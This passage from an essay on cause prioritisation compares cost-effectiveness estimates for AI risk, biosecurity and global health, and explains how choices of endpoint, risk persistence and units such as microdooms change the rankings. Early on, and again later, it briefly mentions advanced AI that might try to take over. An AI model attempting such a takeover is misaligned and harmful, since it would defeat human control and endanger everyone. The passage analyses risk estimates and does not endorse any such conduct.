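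For global health, by contrast, the list gives only the reducible part of the world's ill health. It says that around 10 million people a year in poorer countries die of illnesses that "can be very cheaply prevented or managed", which would add up to 800 million deaths over 80 years. The AI figure includes danger that effort may be unable to remove, while the health figure leaves out deaths that nobody can prevent cheaply, so comparing the two figures alone favours AI. However, the note also says that AI is less tractable than global health, and it describes the factor of 100 as an attempt to balance all the considerations, not just scale.

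The same note suggests that 10,000 determined people could plausibly lower the risks from AI "by 1%", which would be at least as good as saving 80 million lives. That is 8,000 lives per person, perhaps 20 times as many as one person could save by donating to global health over a career. Since 80 million is 1% of humanity, "by 1%" must mean one percentage point. If the group instead removed 1% of a 10% risk, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, or 800 per person, and the advantage over the donor would fall from about 20 times to about two.

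Todd comes closest to defining an endpoint when he imagines that AI alignment and control are "totally solved", so that people are confident advanced AI will act as intended and not try to take over. He adds that humanity would still be in danger, because a company or a dictator could use obedient AI to seize power. He also writes that some researchers think solving alignment is basically impossible with current methods, others expect companies to manage it in the normal course of their work, and most of the AI safety community is betting that a lot of careful research could succeed. These groups would give very different values for the reducible share, φ.

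### A $250 billion biosecurity programme

A published calculation can show which assumptions change a ranking. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction from disease. Their programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimal international standards, which the World Bank had estimated would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a century of protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed that it would cut the extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone designing a pathogen that dangerous would probably try to defeat medical countermeasures.

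They used the formula

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

Here C is the cost, N is the number of extinction-level events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. They set L at 10^16, roughly ten billion people living for a million years.

N is very uncertain, so they estimated it in three ways. The first uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

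The second estimate starts from a report on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The report put the chance that an accident in an American laboratory starts a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled that chance to include deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. They call the last figure somewhat arbitrary.

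The third extrapolates from past terrorism and war. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If that pattern holds for attacks that kill more than five billion people, and a tenth of those attacks would end in extinction, the risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.5 in a million.

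Thorstad recalculated all three results with the other dangers included. He assumed a total risk r that stays the same in every century unless the programme lowers it, and a population of ten billion, which means 10^12 life-years per century. If the biological part of the risk is p, a permanent cut of 1% in p adds

10^12 × 0.01p ÷ [r × (r − 0.01p)]

life-years in expectation. A cut that lasts only for this century adds 10^12 × 0.01p ÷ r. With p at 2% and r at 20%, the permanent cut adds about five billion life-years and the temporary one adds one billion, so $250 billion buys life-years at $50 or $250 each. The table gives his published figures, in dollars per life-year.

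| Source of the estimate | Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost | Total risk 20%, permanent cut | Total risk 20%, this century only | Total risk 1%, permanent cut | Total risk 1%, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | 0.125 to 5 | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 13 to 50 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 60,000 to 3.1 million | 30 to 1,500 | 3,000 to 150,000 |
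| Terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 35,000 to 100,000 | 18 to 50 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

Two inputs for the survey row need correcting. Thorstad's table gives the lower survey estimate as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, so the upper costs in his columns are ten times too low. The $200 should be $2,000, and the $1,000 should be $10,000. The $13 in the last column also assumes a biological risk of 2%, although the total risk is only 1%. If all of the 1% were biological, the figure would be $25.

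Thorstad compares these costs with a benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best work in global health, based on estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that saving a life costs several thousand dollars. If the total risk is 20% per century, the survey estimate's range includes the benchmark for a permanent cut and is above it for a temporary one. The other two estimates are at least 70 times the benchmark. If the total risk is 1% and the cut is permanent, biosecurity costs less than the benchmark in two rows and in part of the third.

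The choice between zero, a background rate and the reducible part as the endpoint causes none of these reversals. In the original formula, N × L is the whole harm and R is a share of it, so both use the zero endpoint. If only a tenth of the biological risk were reducible, Millett and Snyder-Beattie could have divided N by ten and raised R from 1% to 10% without changing any cost.

Raising the total risk lowers the value at stake, because a future with a 20% risk in every century is much shorter than a million years. When a risk recurs, the endpoint includes how long the solution lasts, so replacing a permanent cut with a temporary one changes the endpoint. That change raises the cost fivefold if the total risk is 20% per century, and a hundredfold if it's 1%.

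Even that change may correct a claim that Millett and Snyder-Beattie didn't make. Thorstad reads their 1% cut as applying in all periods, but they describe the $250 billion as buying "1 century's worth of global protection". If they meant the cut to last only a century, the original figures should be compared directly with the "this century only" columns. At a total risk of 20%, the cost then rises by a factor of 2,000, entirely because the expected future is shorter. The original figures would be about right for someone who thinks the present danger will pass and later centuries will each carry a risk of about 0.01%.

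Thorstad also changes the value at stake by questioning the assumption of ten billion people in every century. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. With 30 billion lives of 100 years each, the survey estimate is about $420 to $17,000 per life-year, even if humanity faces no other dangers.

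### Whether the recalculation changes the ranking

Toby Ord wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Thorstad's paper that it is reasonable to assume humanity will last as long as a typical species, but more contentious to assume the risk will stay high. Uncertainty about the later risk tends to raise the expected length of the future. Nautiluses have survived for about 500 million years, so a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long would alone give humanity an expected 1.25 million years. Ord accepts that if the risk stays high, the benefits fall from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'". He suggests a better criticism would be that such estimates get most of their value from a small chance of an enormous future, and people might doubt that expected value is the right guide in those cases.

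The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes the same reply more forcefully in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring extinction risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy humanity first. Together these lower the value of preventing an extinction by a factor of 100, which he regards as trivial when the future might hold 10^52 people.

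A factor of 100 does matter, though, when applied to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's million years on Earth, because it raises the survey estimate to between $12.50 and $500 per life-year, a range that includes Thorstad's benchmark. The reply therefore works best for people who expect a far larger future than the original calculation assumes. A commenter on the post points out that this changes the argument for reducing existential risk, since supporters would also have to believe that a powerful technology could remove all the other dangers. Another objects that very large payoffs usually become less likely as they grow.

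The replies give a good reason not to treat a permanent 20% risk as certain, but they don't settle how likely a long future is. That likelihood affects the ranking of biosecurity and global health far more than the choice among the three endpoints does.

### What a government should pay

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also repeated their calculation with a discount rate of 5% a year, which gives almost no weight to distant generations. The survey estimate rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 per life-year. That is far more than the best global health work costs, but less than the $100,000 that rich countries often consider reasonable to pay for a year of healthy life.

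Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter. They don't want governments to rely on the value of future generations, because people alive today could then have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept those sacrifices. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much as one based on the value of future generations.

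Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and the world's population will stay below nine billion until 2035. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is therefore at least five ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%, which is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

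The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. Ord's 10% for AI covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could include a takeover that leaves most people alive. But extinction would kill everyone, not five ninths of the population. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that most of the danger from AI and pandemics may come after the next decade.

A cost-benefit analysis values the reduction in risk, so errors in the total may not matter much. Suppose a programme would lower the risk over a decade by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. Each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.056 percentage points. At $10 million per life, the value Jones uses, this is worth about $5,600 per person, or $1.9 trillion for a population of 340 million. The government should pay any price below that if it has no better use for the money. The answer would be the same if the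 risk started at 5%, and Ana, Ben and Carla could all accept it.

### Percentage points, microdooms and log-odds

Small reductions in risk are often easier to discuss in smaller units. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so a basis point equals 100 microdooms. The stipulated project that spends $100 million to lower the AI risk from 10% to 9.5% removes half a percentage point, which is 50 basis points or 5,000 microdooms. It costs $200 million per percentage point, $2 million per basis point and $20,000 per microdoom.

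Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme is much more expensive by this measure. In the best case in their survey estimate, it removes 1% of a 2% risk, which is 200 microdooms at $1.25 billion each. In the worst case, it removes five, at $50 billion each. Thorstad's recalculation doesn't change these costs, but it reduces the number of life-years saved by removing a microdoom, from ten billion in the original calculation to five million if the total risk is 20% in every century and the cut lasts for only one.

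A government that counted only its own citizens would use a different value again. In a country of 340 million, a microdoom of extinction means 340 expected deaths, and preventing them is worth $3.4 billion at $10 million per life. The best case would be worth buying at that value and the worst would not, if we ignore the difference between a risk this decade and one spread over a century.

These units make an endpoint unnecessary, but a price per microdoom doesn't show how many microdooms can be removed. Carla thinks effort could remove four of the ten percentage points of risk, or 40,000 microdooms. If only a hundredth of the risk were reducible, the total would be 1,000. A donor with $100,000 doesn't need to know which figure is right, but a government planning decades of spending does. The price also doesn't show the period over which the risk applies, the danger from other causes or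 the length of the future.

A relative reduction hides the size of the risk. Halving a risk of 0.001% sounds more impressive than lowering one from 10% to 9.5%, but it removes five microdooms instead of 5,000. (For permanent cuts in a danger that returns every century, relative reductions can still be the better guide.)

The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. A risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.20.

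| Fall in risk | Microdooms removed | Relative cut | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 49.5% | 5,000 | 1% | 0.020 |
| 10% to 9.5% | 5,000 | 5% | 0.057 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 5,000 | 50% | 0.698 |
| 10% to 1% | 90,000 | 90% | 2.398 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 9,000 | 90% | 2.312 |

The last two rows show why somebody might use log-odds and how they can mislead. Suppose two independent safeguards each stop nine catastrophes in ten. The first lowers the risk from 10% to 1%, and the second lowers it from 1% to 0.1%. They reduce the log-odds by almost the same amount, which fairly describes how well each safeguard works, but the first prevents ten times as many expected deaths. Multiplying a small fall in log-odds by p × (1 − p), where p is the risk, gives the approximate fall in probability, so a fall of 0.057 at a risk of 10% converts to about half a percentage point.

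Ana's endpoint is also unusable with log-odds, because a probability of zero has log-odds of minus infinity. Any finite improvement in log-odds is therefore an infinitely small share of a complete solution.

### AI and a disease with three sets of endpoints

The figures in this comparison are hypothetical. Over the next century, there is a 10% chance that AI kills eight billion people, and effort could remove a tenth of that risk. A disease will kill two million people a year, or 200 million over the century, and effort could prevent nine tenths of those deaths. The world plans to spend $10 billion on each problem over the century. Doubling either budget would remove a tenth of the reducible part of that problem. Only deaths among these people count, and all count equally.

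| Endpoints used | AI: scale (deaths) | AI: share solved by a doubling | AI: deaths prevented | Disease: scale (deaths) | Disease: share solved by a doubling | Disease: deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 800 million | 1% | 8 million | 200 million | 9% | 18 million |
| Reducible for both | 80 million | 10% | 8 million | 180 million | 10% | 18 million |
| Zero for AI, reducible for the disease | 800 million | 1% | 8 million | 180 million | 10% | 18 million |
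| As above, but with AI's solvability measured on its reducible part | 800 million | 10% | 80 million | 180 million | 10% | 18 million |

In the first three rows, another $10 billion prevents 8 million expected deaths if spent on AI, at $1,250 per life, and 18 million if spent on the disease, at about $556 per life, so the disease is the better choice. The third row uses a different endpoint for each problem and still gives the right answer, because within each problem, scale and solvability use the same endpoint.

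In the last row, AI is ahead by a factor of more than four, at $125 per life. It ranks ahead only because the 1/φ error inflates the figure for AI tenfold here.

Someone who looked only at scale would rank AI highest in the first row and the disease highest in the second. Both rankings are correct, but neither shows where the next $10 billion should go. The first compares how much harm the problems are expected to do, and the second compares how much of that harm people could prevent.

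The error in the last row would be easy to miss, especially if different people estimated scale and solvability, because 10% looks like an ordinary solvability figure. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a forum post, quotes a statement from 80,000 Hours saying that it regularly surveys both domain experts and generalist advisers about the most pressing problems. Anyone who multiplies estimates from the two groups has to check first that both assumed the same endpoint.

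AI could still legitimately overtake the disease. The extra $10 billion lowers the AI risk by 0.1 percentage points, so it does more good than spending on the disease if losing humanity is worse than 18 billion deaths. The 8 billion people alive today plus the 20 to 30 billion future people in Geruso and Spears's projection would exceed that threshold. If only a hundredth of the AI risk were reducible, the threshold would be 180 billion, far above even the top of that projection.
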